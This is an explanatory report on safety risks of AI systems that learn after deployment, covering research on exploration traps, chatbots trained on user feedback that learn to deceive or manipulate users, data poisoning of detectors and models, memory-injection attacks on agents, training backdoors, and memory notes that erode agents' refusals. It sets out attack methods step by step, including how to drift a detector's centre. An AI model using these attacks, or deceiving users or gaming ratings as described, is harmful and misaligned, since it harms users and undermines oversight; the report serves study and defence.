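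In their setting, an agent acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and repeats this for ever. Its environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including one with traps that the agent can't leave. The value of the agent's policy at time t is the expected weighted average of the rewards still to come:

V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

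The weights γ, which have a finite sum, determine how much future rewards count. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This requirement is weaker than low regret, because an agent at the bottom of a lift shaft meets it if no policy could do better from there.

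The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. Under these assumptions, any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible once there is no longer a recognisable situation that the agent keeps returning to and in which a particular course of action would have at least a fixed chance of causing the event. A capable agent in the real world normally has many ways to cause its own destruction, so Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer do so.

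To see why, suppose an agent keeps returning to the top of a staircase but only ever tries a certain manoeuvre there five times. A second environment is identical, except that after a sixth try every reward is 1 for ever. The agent never makes that sixth try, so its experience and actions are the same in both environments. In the second, trying the manoeuvre again whenever it was at the staircase would give it a value of 1. Its actual value stays below 1, because the environment it experiences offers no way to get a reward of 1 for ever, and the gap never closes. The agent therefore isn't asymptotically optimal in the second environment.

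To satisfy the definition everywhere, the agent has to try every such manoeuvre infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these manoeuvres has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most 0.99ⁿ. That limit is 37% for 100 tries and 0.004% for 1,000, and it approaches zero as the number of tries grows.

Gradually reducing exploration doesn't avoid the problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that explores more often when it expects to learn more. Inq explores less as it learns, but the theorem still applies because Inq has the strong guarantee. A slightly weaker result holds for agents whose gap closes only on average.

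We can conclude less from the theorem about any particular machine. It concerns unlimited time and doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, so a robot that works for five years might never experience it. It also applies only to agents that treat every computable environment as possible, whereas designers rule out many. Nor is it always bad for an event to become inaccessible. A delivery robot in a building without stairs can't fall down them, but it isn't incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues make the same exception for a chess program. The theorem does establish that eventual optimality is the wrong goal for a machine that can make permanent mistakes.

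An agent that weighs the likely benefit of each experiment can stop experimenting. In an example from the paper, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing at first but might start to give 1 at some unknown time. If the other action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will is 1 in 103. Trying it once more then has a value of at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the familiar action, so the agent stops trying it. The agent may miss something good, so it doesn't have the guarantee.

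### Safer ways to explore

One alternative is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealised agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the result. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The proof requires that the agent's list of possible mentors includes the real one and that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead. In a simple simulated environment with a trap, Mentee did better than both its rather weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

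This makes safety depend on the mentor, who must be trusted not to cause the disaster. A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions, which would interfere less with its work. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can recognise the danger in time. They doubt that a mentor always can, because a person may have avoided some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only by never thinking of it.

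A simpler approach is pessimism, which means assuming the worst about any option the system hasn't tried. Suppose a robot knows that one corridor takes 60 seconds, while an untried corridor might take anywhere from 40 to 90. A pessimistic robot assumes 90 and keeps to the first. If the other corridor really takes 45 seconds, the robot loses 15 seconds on every trip, or 15 minutes a day at 60 trips. That loss is worth accepting if the untried corridor might contain a staircase the robot could fall down, but a drug-discovery system that refused every uncertain experiment would be of little use.

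The agent could also explore in simulation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, survey agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, often where mistakes are irreversible. They report a shift towards training these agents in learned models of the software, mainly because real programs respond slowly. In such a model, an agent can also delete a file or send an email without real consequences. But the agent learns from the model's predictions, so if the model wrongly predicts an "undo" button after a bank transfer, the agent may rely on a button that doesn't exist.

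Learning from a fixed record removes the risk of exploration. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend it for areas such as healthcare and industrial control, but warn that the system may behave unpredictably if its work differs even slightly from the record. Online learning was supposed to cope with this kind of distribution shift.

### Systems that shape their own data

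Exploring too little causes a different problem. Suppose the robot does try the second corridor, but a bed is blocking it that morning and the trip takes 90 seconds. From then on the robot uses the first corridor and collects thousands more measurements there. It collects none from the second, so its mistake about that corridor can last indefinitely. Each new measurement is accurate, but the robot's own choices determine which measurements it gets. Composer's broken tool calls had a similar effect, since they removed its likely failures from the training data.

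When a system learns from people, its behaviour can also change how they respond. Meta's experiment with heart reactions documents one round of this feedback loop. Users left hearts on some of the chatbot's replies. Meta trained a second model to predict which replies would get hearts, then used its predictions to train the next version of the chatbot. Because hearts were rare, Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with one to 10% in the million examples they used. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the second model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users left hearts.

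People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped. Both versions of the chatbot trained on hearts scored lower on safety, even though a separate safety reward was meant to prevent this.

If Meta had collected its next batch of data from the version with the larger weight on hearts, the batch would also have contained about four times as many goodbyes. Further training might have increased the goodbyes again if users still liked them, or reduced them if users had tired of them. Han and colleagues measured only one round, so we can't tell which would have happened.

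### Learning to mislead the people who reward it

Williams and colleagues ran the loop many times with simulated users. In each round they collected conversations with the latest version of a chatbot, labelled those that users had liked or disliked most, and trained a new version. The chatbot behaved well at first in nearly every case, but within a few rounds it had learned to deceive or manipulate the users who rewarded this. In one task, users asked for advice because they were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which changed what users did and therefore how they rated it. Williams and colleagues accept that this task's setup was unrealistic.

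The rewards help explain the finding that a chatbot would target a susceptible 2% of users. In an invented example, good advice earns 1 point from an ordinary user and 0 from a susceptible one, and bad advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 points per user, while giving bad advice only to the susceptible users earns 1.00. The gain shrinks as these users become rarer, but it never becomes a loss, provided that the chatbot can tell the two groups apart.

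Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety data into the training examples, a method much like replay. Even when these data made up 75% of the examples, the chatbot in the therapy task remained about as harmful, although it scored better on standard safety tests. Replay can preserve an ability that new training would overwrite by accident, but here the training rewarded the harmful behaviour.

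They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched to a subtler form of deception. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter therefore has to recognise both tactics.

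Later studies support parts of this without repeating the experiment. El and Zou trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Harmful behaviour became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they examined. With one training method, one model's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Some of the large percentage increases also come from small numbers, such as a 57% rise in misleading sales pitches that amounted to about five more in 1,024.

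El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests what appeals to simulated customers can appeal to real ones too, though it doesn't show how often real customers would be misled.

The best evidence from real users concerns milder faults. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to several models without knowing which was which. These people had rated chatbot replies two years earlier, and the researchers had trained two of the models on ratings from that study. Participants preferred both to the original model, but both were also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The model adapted to each participant's own ratings did only slightly better than the one trained on everybody's. The study didn't test for lies or dangerous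 advice, so it neither confirms nor refutes the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated versions of the same people. The simulations ranked the models correctly overall but predicted individual judgments poorly. They also chose different topics, were more influenced by where a reply appeared on the screen, and responded differently as conversations went on. This is a reason to distrust exact figures from simulated users. They can still help reveal how training goes wrong, but the number of rounds it takes may be quite different with real people.

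### The learning rule and the environment

Some of this unpredictability comes from the learning rule and some from the environment. In the two-weight model, the environment is fixed because the two tasks stay the same. Ordinary training on B leaves the weights at (0, 0.5), while replay moves them towards (0, 1), so the difference comes from the learning rule.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, instead kept one rule and changed the environment. A simulated creature searched a dish for food. Its controller had at most twenty adjustable numbers and received no reward. However, controllers lasted longer near food, and mutated copies of the survivors replaced those that expired.

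In the first version of the dish, a rough guidance signal already brought the creature close to the food. The controllers learned to push backwards almost constantly, which kept the creature just inside the feeding area without using its sensors. Shkolnikov hadn't intended this, and a hand-built controller that did use the sensors performed better. In the second version, the guidance signal was out of date, and the controllers learned to use the food sensor. Time spent near food rose from 3% to between 68% and 86%. The third version swapped the sensor's left and right partway through. A frozen controller then steered away from the food, while those that kept adapting learned the new arrangement.

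This is a toy simulation, but it shows why the learning rule alone isn't enough to predict what a system will learn. In most real failures, the rule and the environment both contribute. The controllers in the previous section became unstable only because their rule kept raising the gain and their sensor was noisy enough to keep triggering it.

| Failure | Depends on the learning rule | Depends on the environment |
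|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Which weights each update changes, and whether old examples return | Which tasks arrive, and in what order |
| Harmful exploration | How often the system tries something new | What happens next, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Distorted feedback | How far each reaction changes the system | How people react to the changed system |

Forgetting is the easiest of these problems to study before release. Given the same starting weights, data and random numbers, a learning program makes essentially the same updates each time, so engineers can run it on a year of recorded work and retest its old abilities as it learns. But the recording can't show what an untried action would have done, or how customers would have reacted to a chatbot that had already begun to change.

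## How outsiders can steer a system that learns from them

In the last section, the delivery robot learned to avoid a corridor because a bed had been left there, though that route may have been faster. Nobody intended this, but a person who wanted to keep the robot out of the corridor could park a trolley there. The robot would measure the trip correctly and still learn to avoid the corridor, as that person intended.

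Data poisoning means planting examples in the data a system learns from to change its behaviour. Fooling a fixed system produces one wrong result at a time, but fooling a system that learns from the encounter can also change what it does later, perhaps for other people. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the system collects its data from whoever uses it.

### A detector with a moving centre

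Suppose a website has a detector that blocks unusual requests, and that a single number describes each request. The detector accepts a request x if it is within a distance r of a centre c. It then moves the centre slightly towards the accepted request:

new c = c + η(x − c)

The step size η plays the same part as the 20% in the wet-floor robot's rule. Honest requests are all at 0, so the centre starts there. An attacker wants to send a harmful request at 1.1r, which the detector would reject. The attacker therefore sends harmless requests at the very edge of the accepted range, c + r, and each one pulls the centre outwards by ηr. Each honest request pulls it back by ηc. If the attacker sends a share p of all requests, the average movement per request is

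η[pr − (1 − p)c]

This is zero when c = r × p/(1 − p), so the centre settles there.

| Attacker's share of requests | Centre settles at | Furthest request accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01r | 1.01r |
| 5% | 0.05r | 1.05r |
| 10% | 0.11r | 1.11r |
| 25% | 0.33r | 1.33r |
| 50% | r | 2r |
| More than 50% | Never settles | No limit |

With a 10% share, the attacker can get the harmful request accepted. With more than half, the centre moves beyond r. The detector then rejects the honest requests at 0 because they are too far away, so they no longer pull the centre back and it keeps moving away.

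A smaller step slows the attack but doesn't change where the centre settles. With η = 0.001 and a 10% share, the centre covers half the distance in about 770 requests.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied detectors of this kind. They proved that the average shift never exceeds p/(1 − p) radii, as long as the detector keeps accepting all honest requests. They then tested this bound on recorded web traffic and 20 kinds of attack. The harmful requests were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to send 5.5% to 15% of the traffic. For one attack the formula gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in simulation the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Sending 15% of the traffic would be hard on a popular website but easy on a quiet one.

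The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker controls everything the detector learns from. The centre then moves by ηr with every request and never settles. A detector that averages all the requests it has seen is much harder to shift, because each new one counts for less. If it starts with 1,000 examples, moving its centre by five radii takes about 147,000 planted requests, compared with 5,000 for a detector with a constant step of 0.001. But it would be just as slow to follow a legitimate change in traffic.

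Honest requests also vary, which can give an attacker with a small share of the traffic more influence. Suppose half of the honest requests are at −0.9r and half at 0.9r, so their average is still 0. If the attacker has 9% of the traffic, the centre settles just below 0.1r. With 10%, it passes 0.1r, and the detector starts rejecting the honest requests at −0.9r. The remaining honest requests then pull the centre towards 0.9r instead of 0, and it settles at about 1.12r, roughly eleven times as far from 0 as with 9%. The p/(1 − p) limit therefore holds only while the detector still accepts the honest requests on the side opposite the attacker's.

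### What Tay learned and what it repeated

The best-known case of users corrupting a learning system is Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. It was soon posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it down within 24 hours. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who it said had exploited a vulnerability. The BBC's *Tay* took this to mean that the chatbot had learned its views rather than started with them.

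Some of Tay's offensive tweets involved no learning. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to, and people used this to make it say offensive things. A fixed chatbot with the same feature would have done so too. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating racially and politically charged messages of its own. Tay may have learned to produce those messages from users, but they may also have come from its original training data or from the conversation at the time, which a fixed model can respond to as well.

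Microsoft has not published enough to settle this. It did not say what the vulnerability was, how Tay learned from its conversations, or how many of the offensive tweets were repetitions. Tay is therefore rather weak evidence about online learning, though it is good evidence that strangers will try to abuse a public chatbot.

### Planted ratings

In controlled experiments, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the replies, as any user can. The attacker gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and gives those replies good ratings. The researchers trained an open model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted.

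One false statement described an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it chose that description in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?" The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

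The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It had no effect on open-ended answers about invented facts or false financial news in training sets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% were planted. With 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With the original 200 ratings, the model left out a security check in 60% of its open-ended coding solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model towards something it can already do is easier than teaching it that a new thing exists. With a second training method, the effect on the invented animal was much smaller, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers.

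Their attack also differs from the one on the moving centre in that its success depended mainly on the number of planted ratings, not their share. With 100 planted ratings about financial news among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Every honest request to the detector pulls the same centre back, but the honest ratings that train a language model mostly concern other subjects, so they do little to correct a false belief about the stock market. The two-weight model in the last section behaved the same way, since no amount of training on task B could change w₂.

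This was a form of periodic updating, so a test before release could catch the false story only if somebody thought to ask about it. The researchers assembled the ratings themselves and used small models, so the results don't show that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot whose owner filters its feedback.

### Planted memories

An agent with an external memory can be steered without training. Suppose an agent reads an email containing an instruction to copy all invoices to a certain address. A fixed agent might obey once, but an agent with a memory might also store the instruction as its user's preference and apply it to every later invoice.

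In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often text planted in one task changes what an agent does in later ones. They gave agents sequences of ordinary tasks in areas such as banking and travel, and planted one text in something the agent read during the first task. The attacker did nothing after that. Across five memory systems, the planted text caused the intended behaviour in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the sequences. Tailoring the text to each memory system raised the range to 30% to 71%.

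Most of the difference between systems arose after they stored the text. Four of the five nearly always stored some version of the untailored text, but one of these, Graphiti, retrieved it in only a third of later tasks, while another, A-MEM, retrieved it in 90%. The attack was also less effective when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, affecting at most 5% of later tasks in any system and none in one of them. But it still worked at least once in up to 45% of the sequences, and a single success may do serious harm if the task is a bank transfer. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cautions that an earlier attack with very high success rates was tested largely under idealised conditions.

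*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which a document that the user shared with an assistant contained text meant to create a false memory about the user. Assistants that managed their own memories stored false preferences and beliefs in 64% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on the model. For memories meant to change how an agent acted, the range was 6.5% to 97%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most resistant. Counting every stage from storage to use, the attack changed 41% to 74% of later conversations on a related subject, but no more than 1% of unrelated ones. A false memory about a favourite brand therefore affects shopping advice and little else, which makes it hard to notice.

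Pulipaka and colleagues then tried attacks on the public websites of three assistants. The attacks succeeded in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. These success rates are not typical, because the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, but the results do show that the problem affects real products.

Companies have already tried this. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that told AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or something similar. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". All came from legitimate businesses, including a security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and says some previously reported behaviour no longer worked when it tested Copilot.

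### Poisoned training before release

Offline learning doesn't remove the danger, since much of the text that developers use for training comes from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents it takes to give a language model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish in response to the trigger.

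A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model tested. Those 250 made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. As with the planted ratings, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. If this also holds for larger models, a developer can't rely on the size of its data set for protection.

Testing a fixed system before release may not reveal a backdoor. If none of the trials contained the trigger, even 3,000 trials without a failure don't show what the system does when an attacker uses it. Freezing the weights then preserves the backdoor in every copy.

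However, Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that a commercial model receives before release. They also chose the gibberish because it is easy to measure, and more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents. They planted a different backdoor, which switched a model's language from English to German, and it gradually weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. Continued learning from clean data may therefore remove some poisoning that a frozen model would keep.

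Attackers are better placed against a system that is still learning, because they can watch how it responds to poisoned data and adjust their next attempt. Someone who poisons a training set has to choose the documents in advance, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Most systems that learn on the job were also trained beforehand, so they are exposed to both kinds of attack, although online learning may help repair the damage.

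### An opponent who finds a weakness

A fixed system has a different problem, because opponents can keep using any weakness they find. Suppose an attacker disguises a harmful request so that it lies at 0.95r, inside the accepted range. A fixed detector will accept it every time, so at 200 attempts a day, 1,400 would get through before a weekly update. A system that learned from the first success could block the other 1,399.

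The moving-centre detector wouldn't do this, because it treats every accepted request as normal and would move towards the attack. Somebody would have to mark the request as harmful for the detector to learn to reject others like it. The attacker might then try to influence those marks too, by reporting honest requests as harmful. Online learning is therefore most useful against an attacker when the corrections come from a source the attacker can't influence, such as the website's own staff.

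Periodic updating can provide much of the benefit of continuous learning if the updates are frequent enough. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, about 42 of the 200 daily attempts would get through before the first update. Kloft and Laskov note that the traffic these detectors monitor keeps changing, so they need regular retraining, and leaving one fixed for years is unrealistic.

### What the defences can and can't do

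In the moving-centre model, limiting how much each source can contribute reduces an attacker's influence. Suppose 1,000 honest accounts each send ten requests a day and one attacker sends 1,111, which is 10% of the total. If the detector learns from no more than ten requests per account, the attacker's share falls to 0.1% and the centre moves by only 0.001r. The attacker would need about 111 accounts to get back to 10%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

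Limits on how much each account can contribute give less protection when an attack's success depends more on the number of planted examples than on their share of the data. If each account could submit only one rating on a subject, an attacker would need 200 accounts to plant 200 ratings. A company with ten times as many honest users would be little safer, because the attacker might still need only about 200 accounts.

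Delay gives people time to check data before the system learns from it. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data for a period such as 24 hours and measuring how many honest requests the updated detector would reject. If it would reject too many, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a while. They proved that this prevents the runaway. If the attacker supplies 10% of the data and false alarms are limited to 0.5%, the average shift is at most 0.117r. In the earlier example with two groups of honest requests, this check would have triggered a reset long before the centre reached 1.12r and the detector rejected half the honest traffic.

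However, the detector also learns honest changes a day late, and an unusual but honest day may trigger a reset. The check also needs a sample of requests known to be honest. If the attacker can get requests into that sample, the false-alarm rate will look lower than it is.

Filtering is meant to remove planted material before the system stores it or trains on it. Pulipaka and colleagues gave each assistant optimised instructions not to form memories from outside documents. The instructions reduced storage of false preferences and beliefs to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi K2.6 they reduced the rate from 95% to 6%, but it rose to 65% when the researchers adapted the attack to the new instructions. A filter that stops known attacks may therefore do badly against an attacker who has studied it.

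Some planted material also looks harmless to a filter. According to Yang and colleagues, *MemPoison* (2026) showed that filters let through records that do damage only when the agent retrieves several together or when a later event triggers them. A planted rating is even harder to recognise, because it may differ from an honest one only in that the answer it favours is false, and the filter would have to check the answer against the facts to detect it.

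Rollback can undo an attack that the other defences miss, if somebody notices it and knows when it began. Restoring old weights also discards any legitimate learning since they were saved. With an external memory, operators can delete one bad note and keep the rest, but the planted instruction may survive in other notes. In the experiments with tailored text, agents that acted on a planted instruction often recorded what they had done, which created further notes containing it. Deleting only the original would not have removed these newer notes. Depending on the memory system, they were involved in between 37% and 63% of the later tasks in which an agent retrieved planted material.

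The user may also have no reason to look for a problem if the agent still completes its task. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in files, web pages, stored memories and other material that agents used for office work. The agents did something unsafe in 68% of 6,560 runs, and in 97% of those unsafe runs they also completed the user's task.

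## Language-model agents that learn through memory while their weights stay fixed

An agent's memory can make it less safe even when nobody has planted anything in it. Language-model agents that learn through an external memory adapt by adding to their stored experience as they work. A developer might describe them as fixed because their weights stay the same, but a system is fixed only if its stored experience also stays the same.

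### From one task to the next

The agent attempts a task, perhaps using a web browser. It then summarises the record of the attempt in a short note, often judging whether the attempt succeeded, and a program stores the note. For each new task, the program finds the notes that seem most relevant and adds them to the model's input.

Suppose an office agent fails to book a meeting room because it opened the booking form before logging in. It might store the note "log in before opening the form". The next time somebody wants a room, the agent retrieves the note and succeeds. Without the note, the same model would probably fail again.

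The agent's behaviour therefore depends on both its weights and its memory. Testing the model with an empty memory covers only one value of m in the formula output = f(input, m; w). An agent that retrieves three notes at a time from a library of 100 could retrieve any of 161,700 sets of notes, and one more note in the library would add 4,950 sets. Most of these sets probably make little difference, but testing the weights alone can't show which ones matter.

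### Harmless notes and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, built agents from seven language models and gave them notes taken only from harmless tasks. The web agents' notes came from 812 tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, and the household agents' from 269 tasks in a simulated home. They then tested the agents on 100 harmful browser tasks (BrowserART), 657 risky web cases (part of Agent-SafetyBench) and 269 hazardous household tasks (SafeAgentBench). The table shows the percentage of cases in which each agent behaved unsafely, without and with notes.

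| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
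| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Claude's rise on BrowserART was only six tasks in 100, which on its own could be chance. But all 21 figures rose, which is very unlikely to be chance. Claude started out much safer than GPT-4o on BrowserART, yet both rates rose by about 35% of their starting value.

In these tests, the researchers prepared the notes in advance and left them unchanged. In another set of tests, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, and unsafe behaviour rose quickly at first and then stayed high. One agent, built on Qwen3-32B, saw its unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rise from about 52% to over 55% after more than 800 rounds of harmless work.

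Long inputs can make language models perform worse whatever the inputs contain, so the notes might have done harm just by making the input longer. To check this, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes from five models and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. On BrowserART, the longer instructions raised the unsafe rate by at most 3 percentage points, while the notes raised it by 5 to 16. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 37% to 38% with longer instructions and to 51% with notes. The household results were similar, so the content of the notes caused the harm.

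The notes could look entirely innocent. In one household test, an agent was told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet. Its notes included advice to activate key components such as lighting, move objects in a logical order, and break a task into smaller steps. The agent called all three relevant and planned to light the candle and put it in the cabinet. In another test, a note about following a sequence of steps helped an agent plan to open a cabinet and then break a window.

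Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents learn from such notes how to carry out a task but not when to refuse one. Three people examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They blamed most cases on notes that encouraged action, either through general procedures or through steps that are dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something. Retrieving more notes at once also made the agents less safe. Household agents that read seven or nine notes behaved less safely than those that read one or three.

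Part of the increase came from the agent becoming more competent rather than less cautious. In some cases it had previously failed at the harmful task only because it formatted its answer wrongly, and the notes corrected the format. These made up between 18% and 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and at most 17% of the BrowserART cases.

### Notes about refusing

An agent in real use would also receive some harmful requests, so its notes might include refusals. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience. Notes from carrying out the harmful tasks made the agent steadily less safe. Notes from refusing them largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks because it refused some of those too. A mixture of the two kinds of note also protected it, though it again did somewhat worse on harmless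 tasks.

One would expect this if the agent applies refusals as loosely as it applies procedures. It might retrieve a note about refusing to light a candle in a cabinet when somebody wants to light one on a birthday cake. A better note would give the reason for the refusal, but the agent would still have to recognise when the reason applied.

The percentages probably don't describe today's products. The tests used simulated websites and homes, and developers have since released much stronger models than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The household agents' instructions also required them to reply only with a list of steps, which discouraged refusal. But agents with and without notes received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the difference between them. Developers with newer models have good reason to repeat the comparison.

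### How one refund changed an agent's behaviour

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems, then summarized its successful strategies in notes. Its refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

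They also studied agents that learn from ratings. A customer service agent might record that refunds usually earn high ratings and begin to offer them to people who haven't asked. Composer gamed its reward in a similar way, but only after its weights changed, while this agent needs only a few notes in its memory.

To test this, the researchers wrote 40 work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which an easy action had earned good feedback. Each history ended with a new request for which that action was wrong. In one, a medical agent that had earned good feedback for reassuring people told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Across seven models, the agents chose a harmful action in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. The histories were designed to mislead, so this doesn't show how often agents would learn such lessons from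 ordinary work.

In a longer simulation, an agent using Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. According to its logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund since round 50 and received a high rating. In the same researchers' study of self-training, which changes the weights, safety declined gradually. A single note in memory can change an agent's behavior the next time the agent retrieves it, so a monthly check could easily miss the moment when an agent goes wrong.

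A stored lesson can also be a program that the agent wrote for one task and reuses in another. One agent wrote a program that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The program left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. It worked as the agent had intended, but the agent didn't check whether it removed enough for medical records.

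Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references and to make an independent decision each time. The coding agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and harmful choices in the work histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Such an instruction is very easy to add, but most of the damage remained.

### Reading, deleting and restoring notes

Supporters of external memory can accept all of this and still prefer it to changing the weights. A manager can delete a note linking refunds to high ratings, but nobody can find and remove the same lesson among 27 billion weights. Restoring an earlier snapshot of the weights would also remove useful learning, and safety training only partly repaired one self-trained model.

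This helps when a note is obviously bad. It helps less with notes like those in the candle test, because a reviewer would have no reason to delete advice about breaking a task into steps. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) rates memory as only moderately observable because people can read what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions.

Tallam also tested what happens when people undo only the most visible change. The agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, had a written description of its character, with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one favouring quick, decisive answers, let the agent collect notes, and then restored the original description. Another model scored how decisive the agent's answers were.

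| Description | Notes collected under the decisive description | Decisiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 2.0 |
| Decisive | No | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Yes | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Yes | 5.4 |

Restoring the description reversed only 1.6 points of the 5-point change, though the experiment was small, with five test tasks. The rest of the change was still reversible, because the agent's weights had never changed. Deleting all the notes as well would have returned the agent to the condition in the table's first row. But the operator would also have lost any useful notes, so the practical difficulty is working out which ones to delete. That gets harder once an agent has acted on a bad note and written new ones about the result, as agents with planted memories often did.

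### Whether memory could change an agent's goals

An agent that gives too many refunds has learned a bad method. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning after deployment could also change an agent's goals. It describes three ways this might happen and covers changes to both notes and weights.

One is that the job rewards the wrong things. A company can choose training tasks that encourage good behaviour before release, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work its customers give it. The post compares this with people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. An agent judged on its sales might likewise become more manipulative.

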